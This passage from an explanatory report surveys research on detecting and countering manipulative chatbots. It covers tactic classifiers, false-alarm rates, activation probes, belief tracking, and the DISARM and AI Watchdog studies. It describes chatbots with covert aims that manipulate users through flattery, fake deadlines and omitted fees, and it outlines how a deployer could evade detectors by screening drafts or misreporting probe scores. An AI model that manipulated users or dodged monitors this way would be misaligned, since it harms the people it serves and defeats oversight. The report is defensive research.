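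Most of Dana's chat fits the list easily. The compliment is flattery, the remark about other customers her age is an appeal to popularity, the Friday deadline is scarcity, and the incentive is commercial. The missing fee doesn't match any of the 17 tactics, because the list doesn't include leaving something out.

A match doesn't prove manipulation either, since honest advisers use some of the same tactics. PUPPET's definition of manipulation also depends on whether the chatbot is hiding its aim, which is seldom clear from the text of a chat.

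People often disagree about which tactic a reply contains. When Smith and colleagues were building their interface, two of them independently labelled 100 chatbot replies. They measured their agreement with *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people each flag 20 of 100 replies. If they flagged at random, they would both flag about 4 and both leave about 64 unflagged, so they would agree on about 68. If they agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

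The two researchers' kappas ranged from 0.352 to 0.486, which is moderate at best. A language model given the same job barely agreed with them, with kappas from 0.010 to 0.106. In the imaginary example, a kappa of 0.1 would mean agreeing on about 71 replies, only three more than random flagging would achieve.

Smith and colleagues therefore gave up on the classifier. They had the chatbot plan each reply before writing it, choosing at most one tactic and one incentive, and their interface took its flags from the plan. They found the 78% protection using these flags from inside the chatbot, and Dana's bank is unlikely to give her such flags for its own chatbot.

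Shen and colleagues had similar trouble with human labels. Two trained annotators chose the same tactic for 55% of 98 replies, for a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure similar to kappa) of 0.47. They agreed more (0.80) on how strongly a chatbot was pursuing a hidden incentive across a whole conversation. It may be easier to see where a conversation is heading than to name the tactic in one reply, though they rated only 17 whole conversations.

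Software does much better with blatant tactics and narrow definitions. For *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat and barks when a classifier detects one of five patterns, such as hollow flattery or a chatbot's claim to have human memories. They scripted a chatbot to show each pattern at set points while it helped people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. Two of the researchers, who didn't know the script, judged whether replies contained a pattern, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.78. They had an easier job than Smith and colleagues, since a chatbot that says it still remembers the smell of the bread is clearly claiming a human memory.

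The classifier matched the script on 92% of replies when the researchers chose it from nine candidates, but on only about 80% in the experiment. A detector may therefore be less accurate in use than its developer advertises.

People also disagree when they score whole conversations for manipulation instead of naming tactics. *CogManip* (2026) compared an AI judge with human annotators on 1,680 conversations and found a correlation of only 0.459. The annotators used the scale so differently that their scores had to be adjusted for each person's scoring habits before they could be compared with the judge's. A stronger model might follow a list of definitions more faithfully, but it can't closely match several people when they disagree with one another.

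### Why most flags could be wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 chatbot replies are manipulative, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 16 manipulative replies and 98 that are not manipulative.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative replies | 16 | 4 | 20 |
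| Other replies | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags (14%) are correct. The detector wrongly flags a small share of ordinary replies, but there are so many of them that false flags outnumber correct ones by about six to one.

Catching more manipulation would barely make the detector's flags more reliable. If it caught all 20 manipulative replies but still flagged 10% of the others, only 17% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% instead would make 62% of them correct, so a developer who wants people to believe the flags should work on false alarms first.

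Poonsiriwong and colleagues' classifier had a higher false-alarm rate than this imaginary detector. Each participant saw 28 replies, and the script made 10 of them manipulative. On average, the classifier caught 8.7 of those 10 and also flagged 4.4 of the other 18, or about a quarter. About two thirds of its flags were right, but only because the script contained so much manipulation. If one reply in 50 were manipulative, about 7% of the flags would be right at the same error rates.

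Some of those apparent false alarms may have been correct, because a chatbot can flatter someone without a script. But the two researchers who read a sample of 99 supposedly ordinary replies each found a pattern in only 2, so unscripted manipulation can't explain many of the alarms.

A conversation summary can be more reliable than single flags, because manipulative replies tend to come from the same chatbot. If the imaginary detector warned users only after flagging at least four of eight replies, it would warn them in about 79% of chats like Dana's, which has five manipulative replies. It would also warn them in about 0.5% of honest chats of the same length. If 2% of chats were like Dana's and the rest were honest, roughly three quarters of the warnings would be right.

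This calculation optimistically assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent of each other. An honest chatbot with a gushing manner could set off the same false alarm in every reply. Waiting is also risky, because Dana might already have moved her savings by the fourth flag.

### Predicting how far someone will move

Perhaps a user only needs to know whether a chatbot is likely to change her mind, not which tactics it uses. Tactics are not a good guide to this. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the instructions from several earlier manipulation detectors to all 1,035 PUPPET conversations, then compared the resulting scores with how far people's ratings had moved in either direction. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, which are indistinguishable from zero. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of only 0.14.

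A much larger set of experiments by Google DeepMind suggests the same thing. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India who made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt. Others talked to a version with only the covert goal. On public policy, an AI judge found cues in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in how many people the two versions influenced.

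Instructing the chatbot to use the tactics did make it better at strengthening people's existing investment preferences and at reversing their preferences between health supplements. But the number of cues did not consistently predict the chatbot's success.

Tactic detectors can still be useful. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people by undermining their reasoning, even if it doesn't change their minds, and a user may want to know that a chatbot tried to manipulate them. But a flag shouldn't read "this reply is changing your mind", because there is little evidence that it is.

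Shen and colleagues then tried predicting the shift directly. They gave four language models each conversation, the statement the participant had rated and the first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The table compares the predictions with the participants' own ratings.

| | Correlation between predicted and actual shift | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 points |
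| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 points |
| Assuming that nobody moved | – | 15.7 points |

The correlations show that a transcript contains information about whose opinion will change and in which direction. For an individual user, though, the predictions were nearly useless. GPT-4o's average error was only 1.4 points smaller than the error from assuming that nobody's opinion changed, and two of the models did slightly worse than that assumption. Giving the models each participant's age, personality and values made no consistent difference. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

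GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate (0.54) when the chatbot had a harmful aim and tailored its pitch to the participant. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt persuasion is easier to recognize. If so, the method works best on influence that a user might have noticed without help.

A live tool would also lack some of the information that the researchers supplied. It would have to work out which of Dana's beliefs the conversation might be influencing and what she thought of it at the start, and she may mention neither.

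### A shift alone does not show manipulation

Even a perfect prediction, like a stance-tracking chart, would not show whether sound information or the Friday deadline moved Dana from 30 to 65.

A chatbot can also manipulate someone into keeping the view she already holds, as sycophancy often does, and this is easier to overlook. If Dana had begun to doubt the bank's fund and the chatbot had flattered her out of her doubts, her rating might not have changed.

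Describing a shift as manipulation requires evidence about its cause, such as the chatbot's instructions, a false claim it made, or an important fact it left out. A large shift is a reason to look for that evidence.

### Reading the model's internal activations

A chatbot's text may be harmless even when the process that produced it is not. As a language model processes a conversation, each layer of its network represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers have found that some traits, such as sycophancy, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, so they can measure how far a model's activations point in that direction.

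Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, did this for six traits, including sycophancy, toxicity and empathy. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. To find the direction for sycophancy, they wrote five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction to be sycophantic and one to be honest. The model answered the same 40 questions under every instruction, which produced 400 replies, and another AI removed replies that didn't show the intended trait. The researchers then averaged the activations for the sycophantic replies and subtracted the average for the honest ones. The result is the *trait vector*, *v*.

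During a chat, they record the model's activation *a* at the end of the user's latest message, just before the model starts its reply, and calculate a score:

*s = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖²*

Multiplying each number in *a* by the matching number in *v* and adding up the results gives *a · v*. Doing the same with *v* and itself gives ‖*v*‖². Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If *v* is (4, 2) and *a* is (1, 3), then *a · v* is 4 + 6 = 10 and ‖*v*‖² is 16 + 4 = 20, so *s* is 10/20 = 0.5. The activation reaches half the length of *v* in the sycophantic direction. A negative score would mean that it pointed towards honesty.

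To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had Claude write instructions that called for each trait at every level from 1 to 10, ran the model with those instructions, and compared the scores with the intended levels. For all six traits, a straight line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the scores (an R² of at least 0.90). Three people also rated a sample of the instructions, and their ratings were about one point from the intended level on average, so Claude had mostly written what the researchers asked for.

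This fit is impressive, but it comes from a model instructed to behave in a certain way. Sycophancy that emerges during a conversation may look different. In simulated chats with an ordinary assistant, messages written to provoke sycophancy raised the normalised score by only 0.06, while messages written to draw out honesty lowered it by 0.23. Either the model did not become much more sycophantic, or the score did not detect the change.

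When a user's impression differs from the score, it can also be hard to tell which is wrong. One participant described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the top rating for empathy, although its empathy score was negative after every message. Karny and colleagues count this as the participant's error. But if the replies read as kind, that is some evidence that the score was wrong.

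In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested several ways of finding such directions in the same Llama model. The best detection method and the best layer to measure depended on the behaviour and the data. A detector can also learn to recognise something that merely accompanies its target, such as agreement instead of sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio guarded against this by including examples in which the user was right and the model honestly agreed.

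One of their tests for deception shows why the method is still attractive. The test contains pairs of conversations with the same question and answer, but the background instructions make the answer honest in one and deceptive in the other. A classifier given only the question and answer could do no better than guess. The model's activations might differ between the two cases, because the model has also processed the instructions. Dana has the same problem with her bank's chatbot. She can't tell from its remarks about inflation alone that it has a fund to sell, because the remarks would be just as true if it didn't.

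But Dana can't measure the activations, because they exist only on the computer that runs the model and the chatbot's website sends her only text. The bank, its AI supplier, or an auditor with access to the model could calculate the score. If Dana's browser ran the transcript through a downloaded model instead, it would measure how that second model represents the conversation. Each model also needs its own trait vectors, and somebody has to choose the traits in advance. The six traits Karny and colleagues used don't include planning to sell a high-fee fund.

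### Asking the user after every reply

The simplest way to find out whether Dana's opinion is changing is to ask her. Moore, Goodman and colleagues built a research platform, PersuasionTrace, that does this repeatedly (*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, 2026). A participant rates a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argues for the other side, usually over four turns, and the participant rates the statement again after each message. The researchers analysed 255 of these conversations.

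The ratings show movement that a before-and-after comparison would miss. When Moore and colleagues sorted 84 participants by the path their ratings took, about half had barely moved, ending roughly 4 points closer to the chatbot's position. The others moved a long way early in the conversation, then drifted part of the way back, ending about 44 points closer. A tool that asked only at the end would measure the second group after their largest changes had already happened. However, the sorting method would have split people into groups whatever the data looked like, and Moore and colleagues say the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall.

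This method needs no access to the model and no list of tactics, but repeating the question may change the answer. Someone who has just entered 30 three times may enter it again to seem consistent. The question could also remind her that the chatbot is trying to persuade her, or make her think harder about the topic. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that repeated questions can change behaviour and may encourage people to settle on an answer. To measure this effect, researchers could ask some participants after every message and others only at the start and end, then compare their final ratings.

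This may be a benefit if the tool is meant to protect Dana, since she is better off if answering the question makes her stop and think about the deadline. But it is a flaw if the tool is meant to measure influence, because her ratings no longer show how the chatbot would have affected her opinion without the question.

Software could infer a user's state of mind from what they type, without interrupting them. Communications of the ACM's *AIs Capture Trust Cues* describes VizTrust, in which several language models read each turn of a chat and score how competent, benevolent, honest and predictable the user seems to find the chatbot. A dashboard plots the scores during the conversation. VizTrust is intended for chatbot designers. It tracks trust, and a user's opinion can still change while their trust falls.

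Language models can also be poor stand-ins for users. Moore and colleagues had some models play the person being persuaded. These models changed their beliefs more when the persuader just repeated that the statement was true or false than when GPT-5 argued the case. Real people are presumably harder to convince by repetition. A simulated user that kept an explicit record of several related beliefs avoided this mistake, but it was hardly better at reproducing how particular people had responded.

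### When the persuader knows about the detector

A bank that knows which detector its customers use can run the same software on its chatbot's drafts and send only the replies that pass. Even without access to the detector, the bank could tell the chatbot to avoid deadlines and compliments.

How much influence the bank would lose depends on how much the obvious tactics contributed. On public policy, Akbulut and colleagues' chatbot used manipulative cues less than a third as often when it had only a covert goal and no instruction to use them, with no detectable loss of influence. A persuader in that position could evade a cue detector with little loss of influence. In their investment experiments, dropping the instruction did make the chatbot less effective at strengthening people's preferences, so the bank might lose some influence. The chatbot that Salvi and colleagues told to sell books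 subtly also lost some influence, but it still sold far more sponsored books than the neutral one. A detector that forces a chatbot to be subtle may therefore reduce its influence even if it never flags anything.

The bank could also switch to kinds of influence that the detector doesn't check for. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' classifier can flag a chatbot that praises one hotel for several sentences and gives its rival one flat sentence. But it would have nothing to compare if the chatbot never mentioned the rival, just as Dana's chatbot never mentions cheaper funds.

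Activation scores are harder to evade by rewording, since they don't come from the words of the reply. But the bank chooses the model and decides who may inspect it, and it could report scores from a different model.

Dana's own ratings would reveal a shift whatever tactic caused it, but they would also be useful to the bank. Moore and colleagues warn that detailed measurements of persuasion could help people build more effective manipulators. A chatbot that could see Dana's rating after every reply could use the ratings to choose which arguments to repeat.

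## Do live flags and summaries reduce belief change?

Software that decides when to flag a reply is still unreliable. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem in their interface, DISARM, by taking the flags from the chatbot's own plan. This let them test how much flags could help if they were nearly always right. DISARM's 78% protection is encouraging, but the flags may not account for all of it.

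Few researchers have tested such tools during live conversations. Most work on countering AI persuasion is limited to collecting examples and building classifiers, according to *LLM Wardens* (2026). One other live test used an imperfect detector and also found that warnings changed what people chose. Two further tools show what is happening inside the model, but their designers didn't test whether the tools help people resist persuasion.

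### What a DISARM user sees

After the third reply, a notice interrupts the chat to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. It identifies the kind of pressure in the latest reply, whether emotional, cognitive or social. Tags then appear under earlier replies that used a tactic, including ones that seemed harmless at the time. After a short tutorial, the interruptions stop and the user decides how much to read.

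If Dana had DISARM, she could click "Scan" on the reply about Friday, and the tool would explain the tactic and name the hidden incentive behind it, which is to sell her something. It would also dim every reply that didn't use the same kind of pressure, so she could scroll back and look for a pattern.

The summary shrinks to a small corner button that grows and wiggles when the chatbot uses another tactic. Dana could open it to see what share of replies contained a tactic, which tactics the chatbot used and which incentives they served. The summary ends with a note on what a healthier assistant would have done. The scans and the summary both show a hidden incentive, so DISARM combines flags with a form of intent disclosure.

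### What twelve interviews changed

Smith and colleagues first tested a prototype with 12 people from their own networks, all of whom had a degree or were studying for one. Each person chatted with the manipulative chatbot, then reviewed the transcript with an interviewer and explained which flags they had opened or ignored.

The prototype had a panel beside the chat that listed every tactic and incentive so far, with definitions and excerpts. People rarely used it because they found it overwhelming and preferred to continue the conversation. They responded better to a shorter, one-page summary of the same material at the end, so the researchers removed the panel and put a version of the summary in the corner of the chat.

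The tags worked well because people could read them without clicking. One participant had sensed that the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and the tags made the pushing more apparent. The compulsory notice sometimes appeared before people had finished reading the reply it referred to, so the researchers delayed it. A few participants wanted earlier or more urgent warnings, but most did not want repeated interruptions.

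The early chatbot's manipulation was also so blatant that people recognised it unaided and saw little reason to open the flags. The researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. That was a sensible way to test the tool, but the result therefore applies to manipulation that people might well miss. DISARM would probably add less when the manipulation is obvious.

### The main experiment

The experiment included 488 people in the US. They first rated eight statements, such as "Overworking can lead to better outcomes", on how true they thought each one was and how confident they were in that rating. The software then offered them topics on which their ratings were low, and they picked the one they would be most likely to ask a chatbot about.

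Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a harmful hidden aim related to the topic. For example, it might encourage risky decisions when someone asked about managing money. Of the participants, 250 had an ordinary chat window and 238 had DISARM. They sent seven to ten messages, then rated the statement again and answered questions about the chatbot.

| | Without DISARM | With DISARM | Size of difference (standard deviations) |
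|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 | 0.50 |
| Rise in confidence (0–100 scale) | 11.2 | 10.7 | 0.02 |
| "The chatbot is ethical" (1–7 scale) | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.85 |
| "It had good intentions" (1–7 scale) | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.84 |
| "The advice was biased" (1–7 scale) | 4.3 | 5.6 | 0.67 |
| "I plan to act on some of the advice" (1–7 scale) | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.52 |

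After adjusting for topic, DISARM reduced the shift by 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). A rough calculation from the published averages and their standard errors gives a range of about 60% to 98% for the 78% figure.

The way people chose topics could also distort the percentage. As in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, ratings may have drifted towards the middle of the scale, and so towards the chatbot's position, without any persuasion. If that drift was 2 points in both groups, the chatbot's real influence would have been 13.3 points without DISARM and 1.3 with it, and protection would be 90%. Confidence rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, so DISARM didn't leave its users less sure of what they thought, though the same drift may explain some of the rise.

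People's plans to act on the advice changed less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics and motives, but the effect on plans was still substantial and about as large as the effect on beliefs. The flattery experiment showed a larger gap of this kind, with warnings lowering trust but having no clear effect on what people believed about their own conflict.

Smith and colleagues then told all participants about the chatbot's hidden aim and asked again whether they planned to act on its advice. Among people who hadn't used DISARM, the average intention to do so fell from 4.2 to 3.6. That was higher than the 3.2 that DISARM users had reported before they were told about the aim. Warnings during a chat may therefore reduce people's intention to follow the advice more than revealing the aim afterwards does, although people may have wanted to be consistent with the answer they had given a few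 minutes earlier.

### How people replied to the chatbot

DISARM doesn't suggest what to do about manipulation. To find out what people did, the researchers sorted all 1,927 messages from DISARM users into categories. A few fit more than one.

| What the message did | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continued without resistance | 40.5% | "Ok thank you, that could be helpful" |
| Argued with the content | 28.4% | "Provide citations." |
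| Redirected the chatbot or refused a suggestion | 24.0% | "could you stop pushing the paid apps" |
| Expressed disbelief, unease or anger | 7.0% | "go eff yourself" |
| Confronted its motive | 4.6% | "are you trying to manipulate me" |

The first figure makes users look more passive than they were, because it includes messages from before the notice appeared. The notice appeared after each person had received three replies, and each person sent about eight messages in total, so perhaps a third of the messages came from people who hadn't seen a flag yet. The researchers didn't sort the other group's messages, so we can't tell whether DISARM made people argue more.

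People who more often continued without resistance tended to move further towards the chatbot's position, but the correlation was modest (0.28). It may also partly reflect that people who were never going to agree had more reason to argue. Confronting the chatbot about its motive had no reliable link with the direction of the shift, but people did this in only about 90 messages, so the evidence is limited.

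Some users may have resisted without showing it. Dana could thank the chatbot politely and leave her money where it was.

### How much did the flags contribute?

No group in the experiment saw the compulsory notice without the tags, scans and summary. This is a serious gap, because Orchinik and Rand roughly halved a chatbot's influence with a one-paragraph general warning and no flags, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr got a similar reduction with a notice. If DISARM's notice worked equally well, it alone would have cut the shift from 15.3 points to about 7.7, leaving the rest of the interface responsible for only about 4 points of the 12-point reduction. This is only a guess, because the chatbots and topics differed so much between studies, but it would be a mistake to credit the flags with the whole effect.

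The chatbot's instructions may also have helped, because they told it to back off when a participant resisted. If the flags prompted people to object, some of the protection would have come from the chatbot backing off. A bank could instead instruct its chatbot to try a different argument when a customer objects.

DISARM users saw the full summary when the chat ended and then immediately rated the statement again, which made it especially easy to guess what the researchers hoped to find. The researchers didn't ask for another rating a day or a week later, when the summary would have been less fresh in people's minds.

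The biggest problem is still the lack of an honest chatbot for comparison. DISARM's designers adapted their chatbot and belief statements from Shen and colleagues, who did include chatbots with no hidden aim.

The statements included "AI can help with decision making" and "Paid services can be effective for meeting people", which are both fairly reasonable. Someone who resisted the chatbot's influence towards them therefore didn't necessarily avoid a mistake.

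Three of the eight statements were about whether AI is useful, so people who learned that an AI had just tried to manipulate them had a legitimate reason to lower their ratings. But only 58 of the 238 DISARM conversations were on those topics, and the researchers found no sign that the effect differed between topics. Some topics had so few people that the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

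### A barking dog and a worse hotel

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested their cartoon watchdog with a real detector, and measured choices instead of beliefs. After each of the ten scripted manipulative replies, the 150 American participants made a decision about their trip to Paris or their presentation. In one reply, the chatbot warmly praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its rival. Both hotels were real, and participants could look them up.

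Participants were split evenly into five groups. Two groups read a briefing about manipulative patterns before the chat, and one of them also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Two other groups saw the dog bark during the chat, along with a question prompting them to reconsider the reply. One of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to type an answer before continuing.

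| | Choices that followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| No tool | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Live warning, could dismiss it | 53.7% |
| Live warning, had to reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss had a statistically significant effect. In that group, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of people without a tool. The researchers had predicted that requiring a written reply to the warning would work best. It seems to have worked less well than letting people dismiss it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The briefings may also have had a benefit that the experiment, with 30 people in each group, was too small to confirm.

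Strangely, the dog changed people's choices without making them report more manipulation. Participants could click an icon to flag any suspicious message, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the live warnings didn't increase flagging. People may have seen no point in flagging a message the dog had already warned them about, but that wouldn't explain why the warnings also didn't raise their ratings afterwards of how present manipulative patterns had been. They may have doubted the dog, which raised quite a few false alarms, but still looked at the hotels again.

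The fall from 71.7% to 53.7% is hard to compare with DISARM's 78%. Many people would have accepted some of the suggestions without any manipulation, and the experiment had no group that received the same suggestions from an honest chatbot. Apart from two choices between named brands, participants could only accept or decline what the chatbot proposed, and declining a Paris attraction because the chatbot flattered you first isn't obviously a better decision. The compliance figure also leaves out the choices participants made after ordinary replies. Comparing those with the choices made after manipulative replies would help show whether the dog made people more discerning or just less willing to accept any suggestion.

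### Showing what happens inside the model

Karny and colleagues tested a display of a chatbot's internal scores for traits such as sycophancy and empathy. Their 246 participants first chatted for ten minutes without it. In a second chat, one group still saw only a list of the traits. Another saw a circular chart of the scores that the chatbot's instructions produced before the conversation began. The third group's chart updated after every message, and a panel below it plotted changes in a chosen trait. When a trait's score changed sharply, a line in the chat noted it.

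Participants rated the chatbot on six traits before and after each chat, and the researchers measured how far these ratings fell from the internal scores. Without a display, people's ratings were typically off by 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, and chatting with the model didn't make them more accurate. In the second chat, the two displays reduced the error in people's final ratings by an average of 0.36 standard deviations compared with no display. The changing chart reduced it by 0.32 standard deviations more than the fixed one.

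But the researchers marked these participants' answers against the same scores the participants had been shown. Karny and colleagues reply that the final rating covered the whole conversation, so participants couldn't just copy one number. That is fair, though someone with a plot of every score can estimate an average by eye. The result shows that people can read and use the display. Whether they understood the chatbot better depends on whether its internal scores are right.

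The display seemed to prevent some overconfidence. Unlike people with a display, those without one became more confident during the experiment that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, although they got no better at it. Avoiding this overconfidence might make a user more careful, but the chatbots weren't trying to persuade anybody, so the experiment didn't directly test whether a display helps people resist persuasion.

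An earlier display, TalkTuner, instead showed the chatbot's assumptions about the user (Chen and colleagues, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024). According to *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025), the idea came from a chat in Portuguese in which the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT what to wear to a formal work event. ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her with masculine grammar. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine grammar.

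A dashboard from the lab of Viégas and her colleague Martin Wattenberg shows a chatbot's internal estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class, along with its confidence in each. Users can change an estimate and see how the chatbot's answers change.

The lab tried TalkTuner on 19 students. Seven said it made the chatbot more transparent, but some felt watched. Weaver quotes one who found "an uncomfortable element" in the AI analysing them. At a later workshop, researchers worried that such readings of users can reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that a simple dashboard can hide as much as it explains. The study didn't test whether TalkTuner makes people harder to persuade.

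It could still give Dana a way to test the advice, which a flag doesn't. She could make herself younger or poorer in the chatbot's model of her, ask about her savings again, and compare the answers. If the chatbot then recommended a cheaper fund, she would have evidence that the first recommendation depended on its assumptions about her age or wealth. But if it recommended the bank's fund to everyone, the test wouldn't help her find out about the fee.

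## Does showing people how their opinion moved help them?

Stance tracking, which would show Dana her ratings of 30, 48 and 65, has less direct evidence behind it than any of the other tools. Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether it helps chatbot users to see how their opinion has moved.

A few studies come close to testing this. Smith and colleagues and Karny and colleagues built displays that show what the chatbot is doing, but users have to notice any change in themselves. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people talked to a chatbot called Day for a month, then looked at charts of how often they had chatted, for how long and about what. They had become slightly more open to the idea of friendship with an AI, but the charts didn't show that change. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people rated a political issue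 before and after talking to an AI, then explained any change in writing. Everyone had to explain, and only after the final rating, so the study doesn't show whether explaining a change affects it.

Wu and colleagues' slider came closest to showing people how their opinion had moved, more or less by accident, because it kept their earlier rating in view. People still switched to the AI's side in 21% of cases. The study had no group whose earlier rating was hidden, so we can't tell whether more would have switched without seeing it.

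The case for stance tracking therefore has to rest on older research on reminders, false beliefs and biased judgment. Some of that research suggests that showing people a chart alone could backfire.

### Reminding people what they used to think

*On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories* (Greenwald, 1975) describes two experiments that seemed to contradict each other. In both, students agreed to write an essay against their own view, as in Bem and McConnell's experiment. Snyder and Ebbesen had some students organise their thoughts on the issue before writing, and these students changed their opinions less than the others. After the essays were finished, Ross and Shulman reminded some students of the opinion they had given a week earlier, and these students changed their opinions more than the others.

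The timing of the reminder may explain the difference. In *Awareness and attitude change in the forced-compliance paradigm*, Laird varied when 45 undergraduates were reminded of their old opinion. Those who had already drawn a conclusion about their present attitude kept their new opinion, while those reminded earlier didn't change their opinion.

If the same is true of chatbots, a tracker that waits until Dana has settled on 65 to show her earlier answer of 30 may show it too late. It would be better to show her the 30 first and then ask what she thinks now. But evidence from 45 students writing essays is weak support for a rule about how software should work.

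Seeing an old rating can also make the next message more persuasive. In *How Judgments Change Following Comparison of Current and Prior Information* (Albarracin, Wallace and colleagues, 2012), 80 students read two arguments for a compulsory graduation exam and said what they thought of it. After a long personality questionnaire, they read two more arguments in favour, and the researchers asked some of them to compare an earlier answer with their new thoughts. These students ended up favouring the exam more than the others did (6.8 compared with 5.9 on an 11-point scale). They also thought the new arguments were stronger, although both groups had read the same ones.

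In another experiment with 182 students, some received new arguments for the exam and others received new arguments against it. This time the researchers told some students to make the comparison but didn't show anyone an old answer. Comparing increased the change in whichever direction the new arguments pointed. However, students who compared and found the new arguments weak moved away from them, while students who weren't told to compare tended to follow even arguments they found weak.

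That looks like discernment, which a tracker should encourage. But people may call an argument strong because it has already convinced them, and Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't rule this out. Dana's chatbot is also good at making weak reasons sound strong. If she is impressed by the claim that "most customers your age have switched", comparing it with her old view could make it impress her even more.

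### Learning about a shift may not undo it

Suppose the tracker leads Dana to doubt the Friday deadline, and the bank admits inventing it. Her rating might still stay near 65.

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, found that beliefs can outlast the evidence for them. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers told them they had done well or badly. The researchers then revealed that they had decided the results at random before anyone saw a note. Although participants understood and accepted this, those told they had done well still rated their own ability higher than those told they had done badly rated theirs. People who had only watched made the same mistake about the participants.

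A debriefing that also explained how a first impression can persist after the evidence for it is gone worked better, and participants generally gave up their false beliefs about their own ability. The two experiments Ross and colleagues report were fairly small, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female.

Beliefs probably persist because people find their own support for what they have heard. Someone who believes she is good at spotting fake suicide notes may remember that friends always confide in her, and she still has that memory after learning that her test result was meaningless. Dana may likewise have thought of several reasons to like the fund by the time she learns that the deadline was fake. This would also help explain why telling people that autocomplete was biased after they had written with it didn't reverse its influence.

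So a tracker probably needs to tell Dana more than "you moved 35 points". It could explain that she may have come up with her reasons after her opinion changed, and ask which of them she would still find convincing without the deadline. It is unclear how well such explanations work outside these experiments. Psychologists rely on debriefing to undo the deceptions in their studies, but Stefanie Miketta notes in a dissertation that little is known about how effective it is.

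*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) tested two kinds of training. People either watched a video about common biases or played a game that exposed their own biases, gave them personal feedback and let them practise. The game reduced bias by roughly a third immediately afterwards and by about a quarter two months later, and it worked better than the video. This is encouraging for tools that show people their own mistakes. But the game could mark answers as biased because its designers had written the questions to trigger known biases, whereas a stance tracker cannot mark Dana's 65 as right or wrong.

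### Arguing the other side

Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984), in *Considering the opposite a corrective strategy for social judgement*, tested a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. They ran two experiments with about 150 people. One looked at how people judge new evidence on a social issue, since they are usually less critical of studies that support their side. The other looked at how people test their impressions of someone's personality, often by asking questions likely to confirm them.

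Some participants were told to consider the opposite, for example by asking themselves whether they would have thought as highly of a study if the same methods had produced the opposite result. Others saw materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Both approaches corrected people's judgments more than telling them to be fair and unbiased did.

If people had only been trying to please the researchers, the instruction to be fair should have worked at least as well as the procedure. They seem to have needed steps to follow more than a reminder to be fair.

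Dana could use a similar test by asking whether each argument would impress her if a rival bank made it about its own fund. The remark about other customers her age would probably seem weak. The point about inflation would still hold, but it would support the rival's fund just as well. She might then realise that she had heard a good case for investing but almost none for this particular fund, which could lead her to ask about the fee.

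People also depend less on AI advice when they have thought about the question first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested interfaces that interrupted people's tendency to accept an AI's suggestion, including one that made them decide before seeing it. As a group, these interfaces reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

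The shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests the same thing. AI summaries influenced people more when they came before the customer reviews than after. Reviews had about the same influence in either position, and only reviews could replace a first impression. A shopper who starts with the reviews has something to compare the summary with, much like the people who resisted a default after stating their own preferences.

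### When the record is wrong

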